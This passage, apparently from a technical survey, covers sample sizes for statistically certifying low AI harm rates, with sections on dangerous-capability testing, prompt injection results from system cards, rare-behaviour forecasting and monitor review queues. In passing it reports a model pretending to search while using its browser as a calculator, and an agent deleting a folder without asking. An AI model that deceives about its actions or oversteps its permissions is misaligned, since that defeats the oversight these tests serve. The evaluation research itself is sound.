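With a margin of 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality requires 184 million cases for a single rule, because the sample size grows with 1/ε². This is far more than necessary when harm is rare, since the inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when half of the cases are harmless and half are fully harmful. If a rule does harm with a small probability p, the variance of its yes/no scores is p(1 − p), which is less than p. Over n cases, measured harm typically differs from p by about √(p/n). Reducing that error to p takes about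 1/p cases, or 10,000 when p = 0.0001, rather than 1/p².

### Tests that find no harm

The simplest test that takes advantage of this passes a rule only if none of the n cases shows any harm. Suppose the rule in fact does harm with probability p or more. The chance that all n cases are harmless is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−pn). To keep this chance at or below δ, it is enough to test

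n = ln(1/δ) / p

cases. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so at 95 per cent confidence, about 3/p cases without harm show that the rate is below p. For a rate of one in 10,000 the exact number is 29,956. In the running example, 738 cases without harm put the rate below 0.41 per cent.

The test also works for graded harm if every score is 0. Scores cannot exceed 1, so expected harm is at most the probability of any harm.

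To show a harm rate below one in 10,000, testers need about 47,400 cases if they allow one harmful case and about 63,000 if they allow two. They have to fix the sample size in advance, because a tester who plans for 29,956 cases with no harms, sees one and then extends the test to 47,400 has had two chances to pass. A system with a harm rate of exactly one in 10,000 passes this procedure 7.6 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

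Safe systems can also fail the zero-harm test. A system that does harm once in 100,000 cases, a tenth of the rate the auditor allows, fails about a quarter of the time. A system has at least a 90 per cent chance of passing only if it does harm no more than about once in 284,000 cases.

### Covering a whole class

For a list of K rules, the union bound multiplies the failure probability by K, so the sample size becomes ln(K/δ)/p. With 1,000 versions of an assistant and a limit of one in 10,000, about 99,000 cases are enough to certify every version that shows no harm.

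An infinite class needs a version of the uniform guarantee that is stricter about small rates than about large ones. Haussler measured the gap between measured harm r and expected harm s by the relative distance

|r − s| / (ν + r + s),

where ν is a small positive number that sets the scale. With ν at 0.0001, the distance between 0.0001 and 0.0011 is 0.77, while the distance between 0.5 and 0.501 is only 0.001, although the ordinary gap is 0.001 in both cases.

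Suppose the sample is good enough that this distance is at most 1/2 for every rule in the class. For a rule with no measured harm, s/(ν + s) is at most 1/2, so s is at most ν. If measured harm is r, the same condition gives s ≤ ν + 3r. This limit is still useful for a rule that shows a little harm, though it is more than three times the measured rate. A smaller permitted distance α gives a tighter limit but requires a sample size that grows with 1/α².

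For yes/no harm, the probability that any rule exceeds a distance of 1/2 is at most 4 S(2n) exp(−νn/8), where S(2n) is again the largest number of patterns of harm on 2n cases. The bound for ordinary gaps has ε² in the exponent, whereas this one has ν, because the proof uses the fact that rare harms have a small variance. With Sauer's lemma, the condition on n becomes

νn/8 ≥ ln(4/δ) + d ln(2en/d),

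so the sample size grows roughly as d/ν, up to a logarithm. For dimension 11 and a limit of one in 10,000, it is about 14.2 million cases. The ordinary VC bound with a margin of 0.0001 would take about 227 billion.

| Limit on harm rate | One rule, Hoeffding | One rule, no harm seen | 1,000 rules, no harm seen | Dimension 11, no harm seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 59 | 194 | about 16,600 |
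| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 | 986 | about 98,500 |
| 0.001 | 1.84 million | 2,995 | 9,899 | about 1.21 million |
| 0.0001 | 184 million | 29,956 | 99,030 | about 14.2 million |

A more direct argument improves the last column. Suppose a rule with a harm rate above ν shows no harm on the real sample. Once n reaches 8/ν, the imaginary second sample from the earlier proof will contain at least νn/2 harms with probability at least one half. For the real sample to still show no harm after the random swaps, all of those harms must land in the imaginary sample, which happens with probability at most 2^(−νn/2). The resulting bound, 2 S(2n) 2^(−νn/2), requires about 4.8 million cases instead of 14.2 million. But it covers only rules that show no harm on the sample, while the relative distance also gives limits for rules that show some harm.

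Graded harm needs a covering number in place of S(2n), which raises the figure from 14.2 million to about 59 million.

### Severe harms

Suppose an ordinary harmful answer scores 1 and a catastrophe scores 10,000. A catastrophe that happens once in 200,000 cases adds 0.05 to expected harm, as much as ordinary harmful answers in 5 per cent of cases. A test of 738 cases has about a 0.4 per cent chance of including one.

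Hoeffding's sample size grows with the square of the maximum score M, so certifying one rule to within 0.05 when M = 10,000 takes 73.8 billion cases. Far fewer are needed if the test finds no harm. Expected harm is at most M times the probability of harm, so about 3M/ν cases without harm are enough to show that expected harm is below ν. For ν = 0.05, that is 600,000 cases. The relative-distance bound for a class also grows with M/ν. In all these formulas, M is the worst conceivable score, so a single catastrophe can determine the size of the test even if the system is incapable of causing it.

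It is often better to cap the score at 1 for an ordinary harm certificate and limit the probability of a catastrophe separately. This keeps the ordinary certificate from requiring an impractically large sample, though it doesn't make catastrophes easier to detect. The auditor also has to state what probability of catastrophe would be acceptable.

When harms do occur but scores vary little, variance-based bounds are the better tool. Bernstein's inequality gives the sample size

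n = ln(2/δ) × (2σ²/ε² + 2M/(3ε)),

where σ² is the variance of the scores. For financial losses of up to $10,000 with a standard deviation of $500 and a margin of $50, this is about 1,230 cases, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 73,778. The variance accounts for 738 of these cases and the maximum loss for 492.

Testers rarely know σ, but Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved a version that uses the sample variance instead, with a larger term for M. If every score is 0, their 95 per cent upper limit on expected harm is about 8.6M/n, compared with 3M/n for the zero-harm test. The limit never reaches 0, however low the sampled scores are, because the term in M allows for large harms the sample missed.

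If harm has no maximum, no finite sample can give an upper limit on expected harm that holds for all distributions. Suppose a test samples n cases, and one case in 100n causes enormous harm. The test will miss it with a probability of about 99 per cent. If the harm is 100,000n, this event adds 1,000 to expected harm, and the amount added grows without limit as the harm grows. This is why, in the result of Aiyer and colleagues, no factor is achievable when scores have no upper limit.

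The problem affects at least one common measure of language models, perplexity. It depends on the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability a model gives to a text x. The value of −log q(x) has no upper limit, because q(x) can be arbitrarily close to 0. Aiyer and colleagues construct two models that agree on nearly everything but differ enormously on two rare texts. A sample with neither text cannot show which model is closer to the truth, even though the models may differ greatly in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of that closeness.

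If testers know that the variance is at most σ², a finite sample is enough, even if losses have no maximum. By Chebyshev's inequality, σ²/(δε²) cases are enough, which is 2,000 in the example of financial losses. Testers cannot get this limit on the variance from the sample alone, because an unseen extreme loss could raise the variance as easily as the mean. They need another basis for it, such as a contract that limits liability or a system that blocks large payments.

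### Concluding that a capability is absent

Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon. One success shows that the capability exists. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) formulates the problem of showing its absence as a one-sided test. Testers conclude that the success rate is below a threshold p₀ only if k or fewer successes in n independent trials would be improbable at a rate of p₀, where k is the number observed. When k = 0, this is the test above. The paper also derives power curves, which give the probability that a test of a given size will reach this conclusion when it is true.

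The sequential version needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which compares the probability of the results so far under two rates and stops as soon as one rate is sufficiently better supported. For example, if the threshold is one in 10,000 and the alternative is one in 100,000, a model with no successes passes after about 33,300 trials. Each success adds about 25,600 trials, and enough early successes end the test with a fail.

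A fixed test that limits both kinds of error to 5 per cent needs about 63,000 trials and allows two successes. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the sequential test needs about 42,000 on average, a third fewer, because it can stop early when the first 33,300 trials are clean. It still needs at least about 3/p₀ clean trials. According to *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026), the average saving grows as the allowed probability of error falls.

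Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. Under the Bonferroni correction, which uses the union bound, a developer who wants to rule out 20 capabilities with 95 per cent confidence overall must limit each test's error probability to 0.25 per cent. This doubles the number of clean trials needed for each capability to about 6/p₀.

Applying these methods to published data showed that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. For example, 100 trials without a success show only that the rate is below 3 per cent. The models may still lack the capabilities, but the tests were too small to support that conclusion.

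The success rate depends on how hard the testers try, and larger samples do not remove this more basic difficulty. A model may fail every trial with one set of prompts and tools and succeed with better ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### What published tests certify

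System cards, which developers publish about their new models, now often give the number of prompt injection attempts. These attacks hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent draws from some population, this shows a success rate below 2.3 per cent in that population. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 232 times as many scenarios.

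The earlier card for Claude Opus 4.8 used 129 web environments with ten tries in each. The technology site VentureBeat reports a success rate of 31.5 per cent before safeguards. If the tries are independent, Hoeffding's margin for a rate computed over all 1,290 tries is 3.8 percentage points. If all ten tries in an environment succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 129 cases and the margin is 12 points.

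VentureBeat reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. The 200 is probably the number of tries an attacker gets per scenario, because the same article reports that attacks on a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time by the 200th. If so, the upper limit on the success rate in new scenarios depends on how many scenarios Anthropic tested, which can't be inferred from the figure of 200. With 200 independent cases, the limit would be 1.5 per cent.

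These numbers also show that attempts on the same scenario are far from independent. If every attempt independently had a 17.8 per cent chance, success within 200 attempts would be practically certain, yet more than a fifth of the attacks still failed after 200 attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures with the same pattern. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time on one attempt and 20 per cent within 15, whereas independence would give 38 per cent. A certificate therefore has to specify whether a case is one attempt or a series. The right choice depends on how many times a real attacker could try.

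Counts of failed attacks also depend on how skilled the attackers were. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent cases, they would put the success rate below one in 2,000. But Willison points out that they don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail.

Tests on ordinary traffic can be much larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from earlier OpenAI models, had a candidate model write the next response, and used another model to grade the results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. One preregistered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. A zero-harm test at this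 rate takes about 100,000 conversations, so a study of this size is large enough to test this threshold.

Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would take 30 million conversations. The grader would also have to recognise the failure. If the grader misses half of all harms, n cases with no detected harm show only that the rate is below 6/n, rather than 3/n.

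Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 in every 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. Simulating more conversations would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected for those differences.

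### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

If a direct test would be too large, testers can try to predict rare harms from the pattern of less rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the harmful behaviour on any one try. Even when none of the sampled answers is harmful, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and these differences help predict what a larger set of queries would produce.

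The method transforms each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed each one. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further factor of ten, the worst query in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 1.7 per cent.

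The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the tail approaches one of three forms, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. This is a reasonable record for a forecast, and much better than that of a simpler log-normal model, which was too low 72 per cent of the time. But a certificate with a failure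 probability of 0.05 may be too low at most 5 per cent of the time.

The tail assumption could fail if a rare phrase always makes the model comply. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains such a phrase. A test of 1,000 requests will miss it 98 per cent of the time, in which case no one could detect the problem from the ten highest scores. The phrase will probably appear at least once in 100,000 requests in deployment.

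Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful text in most of their experiments, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced that computation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that testing one answer per query can miss most of the queries that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful queries, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of them.

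Researchers have used importance sampling to estimate small probabilities of harmful answers. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the altered model gets a weight of 0.001. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling.

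Small changes in wording altered these probabilities by several orders of magnitude. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand after a harmless-looking paraphrase. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor predictor of the risk from similar ones. But Angell and colleagues estimated the risks of 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 paraphrases and used them to predict the worst risks in the rest fairly well.

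Importance sampling is correct on average, but it brings back the problem of large scores. A harmful answer that is much rarer in the altered model than in the original gets a huge weight, and a sample that misses it gives too low an estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the original model into the altered one at each token (a word or part of a word). If the original model makes up one tenth of the mixture, no token can multiply the weight by more than ten. Over a long answer, these factors could still multiply to a maximum weight far too large for a useful Hoeffding bound. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside auditors often lack.

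Other methods change which inputs testers sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that searches for the kinds of input on which a model tends to fail, then weights the results to correct for the search. For error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, the method's estimates have a standard error of about 1 per cent of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 100 million cases to match this precision at a rate of 0.01 per cent.

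Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviours using only a model's answers. At each stage, their method keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers and generates similar prompts whose answers are at least as extreme. If each stage keeps one tenth of the prompts, and after three stages a fifth of them produce the target behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The researchers used this method to estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations.

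Those probabilities refer to artificial prompts, which Eshra and colleagues generate from the token representations of a second language model. Using a different second model changes the prompts and the estimated risk, and the change in risk is often substantial. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to compare models on a common set of prompts, not to estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

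## How complex the rule classes of real systems are

To certify a class, an auditor first needs a limit on its complexity. The usual method is to fix a set of test cases, vary the rule's settings and count the different lists of harm scores that result. The number of cases needed to certify every rule in a class ranges from no more than a single rule needs, for some classes, to more than any feasible test could include, for the weights of a large language model. All sample sizes below are for the running example, with ε and δ both at 0.05.

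### One risk score and one cut-off

The simplest class is the filter with one adjustable cut-off, which has a pseudo-dimension of 1. If refusals are harmless, lowering the cut-off can only reduce harm. The classical VC bound for this dimension requires about 54,300 cases. A special argument for this class reduces the number to 738, the same as for a single rule.

If each answer is either harmless or fully harmful, we can keep the risk score of every request that would get a harmful answer and change all other scores to 2, above any cut-off. Measured harm at a cut-off t is then the fraction of scores at or below t, and expected harm is the probability of such a score. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest gap between the two over all values of t at once. With the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, the probability that the gap exceeds ε at some t is at most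 2 exp(−2nε²), exactly Hoeffding's bound for one rule. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) derives this bound by treating the fraction as a random process that unfolds as t decreases.

When harm is graded, testers can first round each answer's score to 0 or 1 at random, using the score as the probability of a 1. This doesn't change any filter's expected harm, so 738 cases are still enough.

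A filter that refuses everything does no harm by this measure, so an auditor may also want to count wrongful refusals. Suppose a harmless request has a risk score of 0.3, and refusing it counts as harm of 0.3. A dangerous request has a risk score of 0.6, and answering it counts as harm of 0.8. A cut-off of 0.2 wrongly refuses the harmless request, for a total harm of 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 handles both correctly, for a total of 0, and a cut-off of 0.7 answers the dangerous request, for a total of 0.8. Total harm therefore falls and then rises as the cut-off increases.

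The pseudo-dimension is still 1. The harm on each request changes at only one cut-off, so two requests divide the range of cut-offs into three intervals, and shattering them would require four patterns. The sample size increases because each cut-off now has two quantities to estimate. Giving each quantity half the margin and half the failure probability results in 3,506 cases.

Losing the steady rise affects some methods of choosing a cut-off more than others. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) analyses an example in which every cut-off on a grid except the last is too harmful. The method reliably avoids the harmful cut-offs only if the sample is large relative to the logarithm of the number of cut-offs. In this example, harm on a single case can jump up or down at every grid point, whereas with an ordinary filter it jumps only once, so a finer grid doesn't require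 more cases.

Harm can also rise as a filter tightens if the auditor measures it per answered request. If 4 of 80 answers are harmful and a stricter filter removes 20 harmless ones, the rate rises from 5 to 6.7 per cent. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) treats this kind of abstention as one of the most important cases of non-monotonic loss.

### Weighted combinations of scores

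Many filters combine several scores, such as those for violence, fraud and self-harm, and refuse when a weighted sum exceeds a cut-off. With three scores and arbitrary weights, the dimension is 4. It is at least 4 because these filters can shatter a set of four requests, one with all scores at 0 and three that each have a different score at 1 and the others at 0. The sign of the cut-off decides whether the filter refuses the first request, and each weight can then be set to refuse or answer one of the others. No five requests can be shattered, because by Radon's theorem any five points in three dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no plane can separate those groups.

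The classical bound for dimension 4 is about 172,000 cases. If the developer allows only weights of zero or more, so that a higher risk score never makes a refusal less likely, the dimension falls to 3 and the bound to about 133,000. For ten scores with arbitrary weights, the dimension is 11 and the bound is 447,000, as derived earlier.

Engineers need similar numbers of samples to certify control systems. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compares a method based on VC dimension with the scenario approach, which requires the problem to be convex in its unknown coefficients. The VC method allows more general functions but typically needs more samples. By the scenario formula quoted in the paper, 560 samples are enough to keep the probability of a violation below 5 per cent with 11 coefficients and 95 per cent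 confidence. But this guarantee covers only the solution that the optimisation returns, not every setting of the coefficients.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the fraud score is above 0.4, and ends at a leaf that specifies whether to answer or refuse. In *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022) found the exact VC dimension of trees with one test. With ℓ numerical features, it is the largest d for which the binomial coefficient "d choose d/2" (rounding d/2 down) is at most 2ℓ. This gives a dimension of 6 for ten features and 13 for a thousand. The developer can therefore make many more features available to the tree with a comparatively small increase in the sample size needed.

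For a tree with more leaves, they show that the dimension is at most of order T log(Tℓ), where T is the number of leaves. An auditor who needs a specific number can count the possible patterns directly. A tree with eight leaves has seven questions. On m cases, each question can use any of ten features and at most m + 1 distinguishable cut-offs, and each leaf can answer or refuse, so a tree of fixed shape can produce at most (10(m + 1))⁷ × 2⁸ patterns. Using this count in place of S(2n) in the classical bound gives about 387,000 cases. Allowing all 429 possible shapes raises the number only to about 408,000.

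Using the dimension here would have called for more cases than necessary. The same count for a fixed shape shows that the dimension is at most 74, and applying Sauer's lemma with 74 gives about 2.9 million cases. This number is too high because the lemma applies to every class of dimension 74, and most of them are much richer than this one.

Leboeuf and colleagues also used their results to decide how far to prune trees on 25 data sets. Both pruning methods they based on such bounds clearly outperformed two standard ones. This suggests that the bounds rank trees by complexity quite well, even if the sample sizes they imply are far too high.

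### Procedures with tunable settings

Some safety controls are whole procedures. Suppose a monitor flags conversations in batches of 100, and human reviewers have time to read only some of each batch. The system gives each conversation a priority of s/t^ρ, where s is its estimated severity and t is its reading time, and reviewers read in order of priority until their time runs out. If ρ is 0, only severity matters, while a larger ρ favours short conversations. Each case is a whole batch, and harm is the share of its serious conversations that nobody reads.

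A tiny change in ρ can reverse the order of two conversations and change which ones the reviewers reach, so harm is not a smooth function of ρ. Gupta and Roughgarden showed how to handle such procedures, which they call greedy heuristics. One of their examples is a US auction of broadcasting licences that ranked stations by a similar formula.

Their argument starts from the fact that the procedure uses ρ only to compare priorities, so two values of ρ that give the same comparisons give the same behaviour. Each pair of conversations swaps order at no more than one value of ρ. There are fewer than (100s)² pairs in s batches of 100 conversations, so ρ can produce at most (100s)² + 1 different behaviours on all the batches together. Shattering s batches requires 2ˢ behaviours. Since 2²³ is more than 2,300² + 1, no set of 23 batches can be shattered, and the pseudo-dimension is at most 22.

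In this example, the procedure never compares conversations from different batches. Leaving out those pairs reduces the count to 9,900s + 1 and the limit on the dimension to 17. Using the count directly gives a sample size of about 81,900 batches, or about 97,200 if each batch had 1,000 conversations. Batch size has little effect because it enters only through a logarithm. The number of batches is a problem, because a system that forms one batch an hour would need more than nine years to produce 81,900.

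This work started the field of data-driven algorithm design, which studies how to choose an algorithm's settings from sample problems. In *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019) replaced separate arguments for each procedure with a general one. They hold a case fixed and treat harm as a function of the settings, which is often simple within each of a limited number of regions, even if it jumps at the boundaries. Suppose there is one setting, and harm on each case is constant except for at most B jumps. Then s cases divide the setting's range into at most Bs + 1 intervals, so the pseudo-dimension is at most the largest s with 2ˢ ≤ Bs + 1. This bound is 1 for one jump, 5 for ten and 13 for a thousand.

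The count also explains why the binary-digit class, whose harm on case j is the j-th digit of the setting, has infinite dimension. The j-th digit changes 2ʲ − 1 times between 0 and 1, so no limit on B holds for all cases. For rules with p settings, Balcan and colleagues show that if k linear boundaries divide the space of settings and harm is linear within each region, the dimension is at most of order p log(pk).

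A similar pattern appears in economics. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) studies contracts that pay an agent who chooses among n actions. If the contract pays a fixed share of revenue, the class has pseudo-dimension of order log n. If it sets a separate payment for each of m outcomes, the pseudo-dimension is about m log n.

Recent work has found two limits to these favourable results, the first of which concerns the size of the possible loss. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies optimisation procedures in which a learned model proposes parts of the problem to ignore. If a verifier checks every proposal before the procedure uses it, the loss is bounded and the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Without the verifier, the class has the same pseudo-dimension, but no sample size works for all distributions, because a single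 bad proposal can cause an arbitrarily large loss. In experiments with a shifted distribution, unverified proposals lost up to 26 per cent of the best possible value, while verified ones lost nothing.

The second limit concerns settings that affect training, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. A developer may adjust only a few such settings, but each change produces a newly trained model. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) constructs examples in which the dimension grows with the number of settings times the number of trained parameters, so a class with three training settings can be far more complex than one with three cut-offs. Nguyen and Nguyen prove upper bounds for classes with training settings, with matching lower bounds for some of the quantities involved.

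### Rounding the settings

A developer can reduce the sample size for the filters, trees and queues above by committing to a limited set of values for each setting and applying the union bound. With 256 values (8 bits) for each of ten weights and the cut-off, there are 2⁸⁸ possible filters, and about 12,900 cases are enough to cover all of them.

| Class | All real-valued settings | 64-bit settings | 8-bit settings |
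|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of 3 scores | 172,000 | 36,200 | 5,200 |
| Weighted sum of 10 scores | 447,000 | 98,300 | 12,900 |
| Tree with 8 leaves, 10 features, any shape | 408,000 | 68,400 | 14,000 |
| Review queue (batches of 100) | 81,900 | 9,600 | 1,850 |

Even with 64-bit numbers, counting gives a smaller sample than the classical bound in every row. The classical bound doesn't grow with the precision of the settings, but at this margin its constants still make the required sample larger. For the filter with one cut-off, though, a special argument needs only 738 cases to cover all real cut-offs, while the union bound needs about 1,850 to cover 256 of them.

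Gupta and Roughgarden warn against relying on a grid to find the best procedure, because two almost equal settings can behave completely differently. The best rounded setting may therefore be much worse than the best setting overall. This doesn't invalidate a certificate if the developer deploys only rounded settings, but the safest or most useful rule may not be among them.

### Text prompts

A system prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the set of prompts up to a given length is finite. If the operator may choose from 50 approved prompts, the union bound requires about 1,520 cases. If the operator may choose any prompt of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, and the bound requires about 461,000 cases. Each additional token adds about 2,300 cases.

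Testers only need to collect the cases and run the prompts that the developer considers deploying, not all 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts. The larger sample lets the developer read the failures, rewrite the prompt and test again on the same cases as often as she likes, because every version of that length was in the class from the start.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a uniform guarantee for prompts in which the required sample size also grows in proportion to prompt length. Their constants are larger than the union bound's, so the running example needs about 7.5 million cases, 16 times as many. Their more important result is a lower bound, which they prove by constructing a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and a distribution of cases. With 200-token prompts and up to 460 test cases, there is a 95 per cent chance that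 some prompt's success rate on the test differs from its true rate by at least 95 percentage points. The required sample must therefore grow with prompt length unless testers know something about the model. For a gap of 0.05 in a real model, the number of cases needed could be anywhere in a wide range below 461,000.

Plain counting is useless for small tests because, with 1,000 cases, the guaranteed margin for 200-token prompts is 1.07, which is more than the whole range of harm. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) recommends giving more weight to plausible prompts, as Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had done in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. The union bound can give each prompt a share of the failure probability δ in proportion to the prompt's probability under a language model that the testers fix in advance, instead of an equal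 share. If that model gives each of the 200 tokens a probability of about 1 in 20, the prompt needs about 121,000 cases instead of 461,000. Strings of random tokens, which nobody is likely to deploy, get a wider margin.

Akinwande and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that use text prompts to describe each category. For ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the guaranteed error was 32 per cent, within 6 percentage points of the actual test error. This is unusually tight for such a guarantee, but few harm tests have close to a million scored cases. The method also depends on prompts consisting of ordinary tokens. Some developers instead tune "soft prompts", lists of real numbers that they feed directly into the network. These form a much more complicated class.

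### All the weights of a network

The largest class contains every possible setting of a model's weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) studies networks of rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0. The VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension are equal for these networks. For W weights in L layers, their largest possible value lies between c WL log(W/L) and C WL log W, where c and C are constants.

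The dimension can be larger than the number of weights because one real number can store many binary digits. In the network used to prove the lower bound, a weight stores the desired labels of many cases as its digits, and the later layers extract them a few at a time. More layers can extract more digits, so the dimension grows with L.

Their explicit upper bound on the dimension is about 120 million for a network with one million weights in ten equal layers. At that dimension, the classical VC bound would require almost 5 trillion cases, even though the network is thousands of times smaller than a current language model.

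Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved a similar result for transformers in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*. The dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), where T is the input length, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. The bound grows only logarithmically with T, so long inputs are not the main problem. However, the result is for "hard" attention, which puts weight only on the highest-scoring positions. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads weight over all positions. Yang and colleagues avoid softmax because it can simulate a type of unit for which the known dimension bounds are much worse.

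Random sampling of the output can raise the dimension further. *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) considers a tiny text generator in which a weighted sum of d inputs determines the next token. If the generator is deterministic, the dimension is at most of order d². If it draws each token at random, the pseudo-dimension of its output probabilities can be exponential in d for some output lengths. Treating the random draws as part of the case makes each step an ordinary linear comparison. The dimension is then at most of order d times the number of steps, which helps when outputs are short.

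Counting the settings that a computer can store doesn't give a practical sample size either, as with the earlier 100-megabyte network. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, this method requires about 18 trillion cases, which a service with a million requests a day would take almost 50,000 years to collect. With one million cases, the guaranteed margin is about 210, which is uninformative because harm can't exceed 1.

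Networks of this size can shatter sets of cases far larger than any test set, so a better proof would not solve this problem. A test can entirely miss the harm that some parameter settings cause, as it can when the dimension is infinite. A uniform guarantee has to cover these settings even if ordinary training would never produce them.

Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds for large models by no longer treating all settings equally. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) recommends asking in advance which networks are likely instead of counting them all. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) replaces the logarithm of the count with the length of a compressed description of the weights. These bounds are for text prediction, where developers have billions of tokens. With 10,000 harm cases and a margin of 0.05, the description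 can be at most 66 bits long, about eight letters of plain text. Because the code must be fixed before the test, 66 bits are enough to pick one model from a prepared list but not to describe a newly trained one.

### Fixed weights and adjustable controls

If the developer freezes the weights before the test and allows only the surrounding controls to vary, the size of the model no longer affects the complexity of the rule class. The model is then a fixed part of how each case gets its harm score, and the class contains only the different settings of the controls.

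Suppose an operator can choose one of 50 approved prompts, one of four sampling temperatures (which control how random the answers are), one of three sets of tools, and any cut-off for the refusal filter. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all cut-offs at once for each combination of prompt, temperature and tools, so the union bound is needed only over the 600 combinations. About 2,020 cases are enough to certify every configuration, or about 8,600 if wrongful refusals also count as harm.

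Collecting 2,020 cases may be the easier part of such a test. To measure harm for all 600 combinations, testers have to run the model and score its answers about 1.2 million times. The cut-offs require no extra runs, because testers can record the risk scores and apply any cut-off afterwards. Testers can also skip combinations that nobody intends to use, since the guarantee holds whether or not they measure every rule in the class. They can add a fine-tuned version of the model to the list if it exists before the test, but the certificate doesn't cover versions trained later.

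## Agents that act over many steps

Testers can store 738 requests and score any refusal filter on them, because the requests don't depend on the filter. But an agent's actions change what it sees next. Consider an assistant that reorganises a company's files and, before each operation, either goes ahead or asks an employee to confirm. In one recorded run, it deleted a folder at step 3 without asking. A more cautious policy (a decision rule that acts over several steps) would have asked, but the record doesn't contain the employee's reply or the files the assistant would have seen at step 4.

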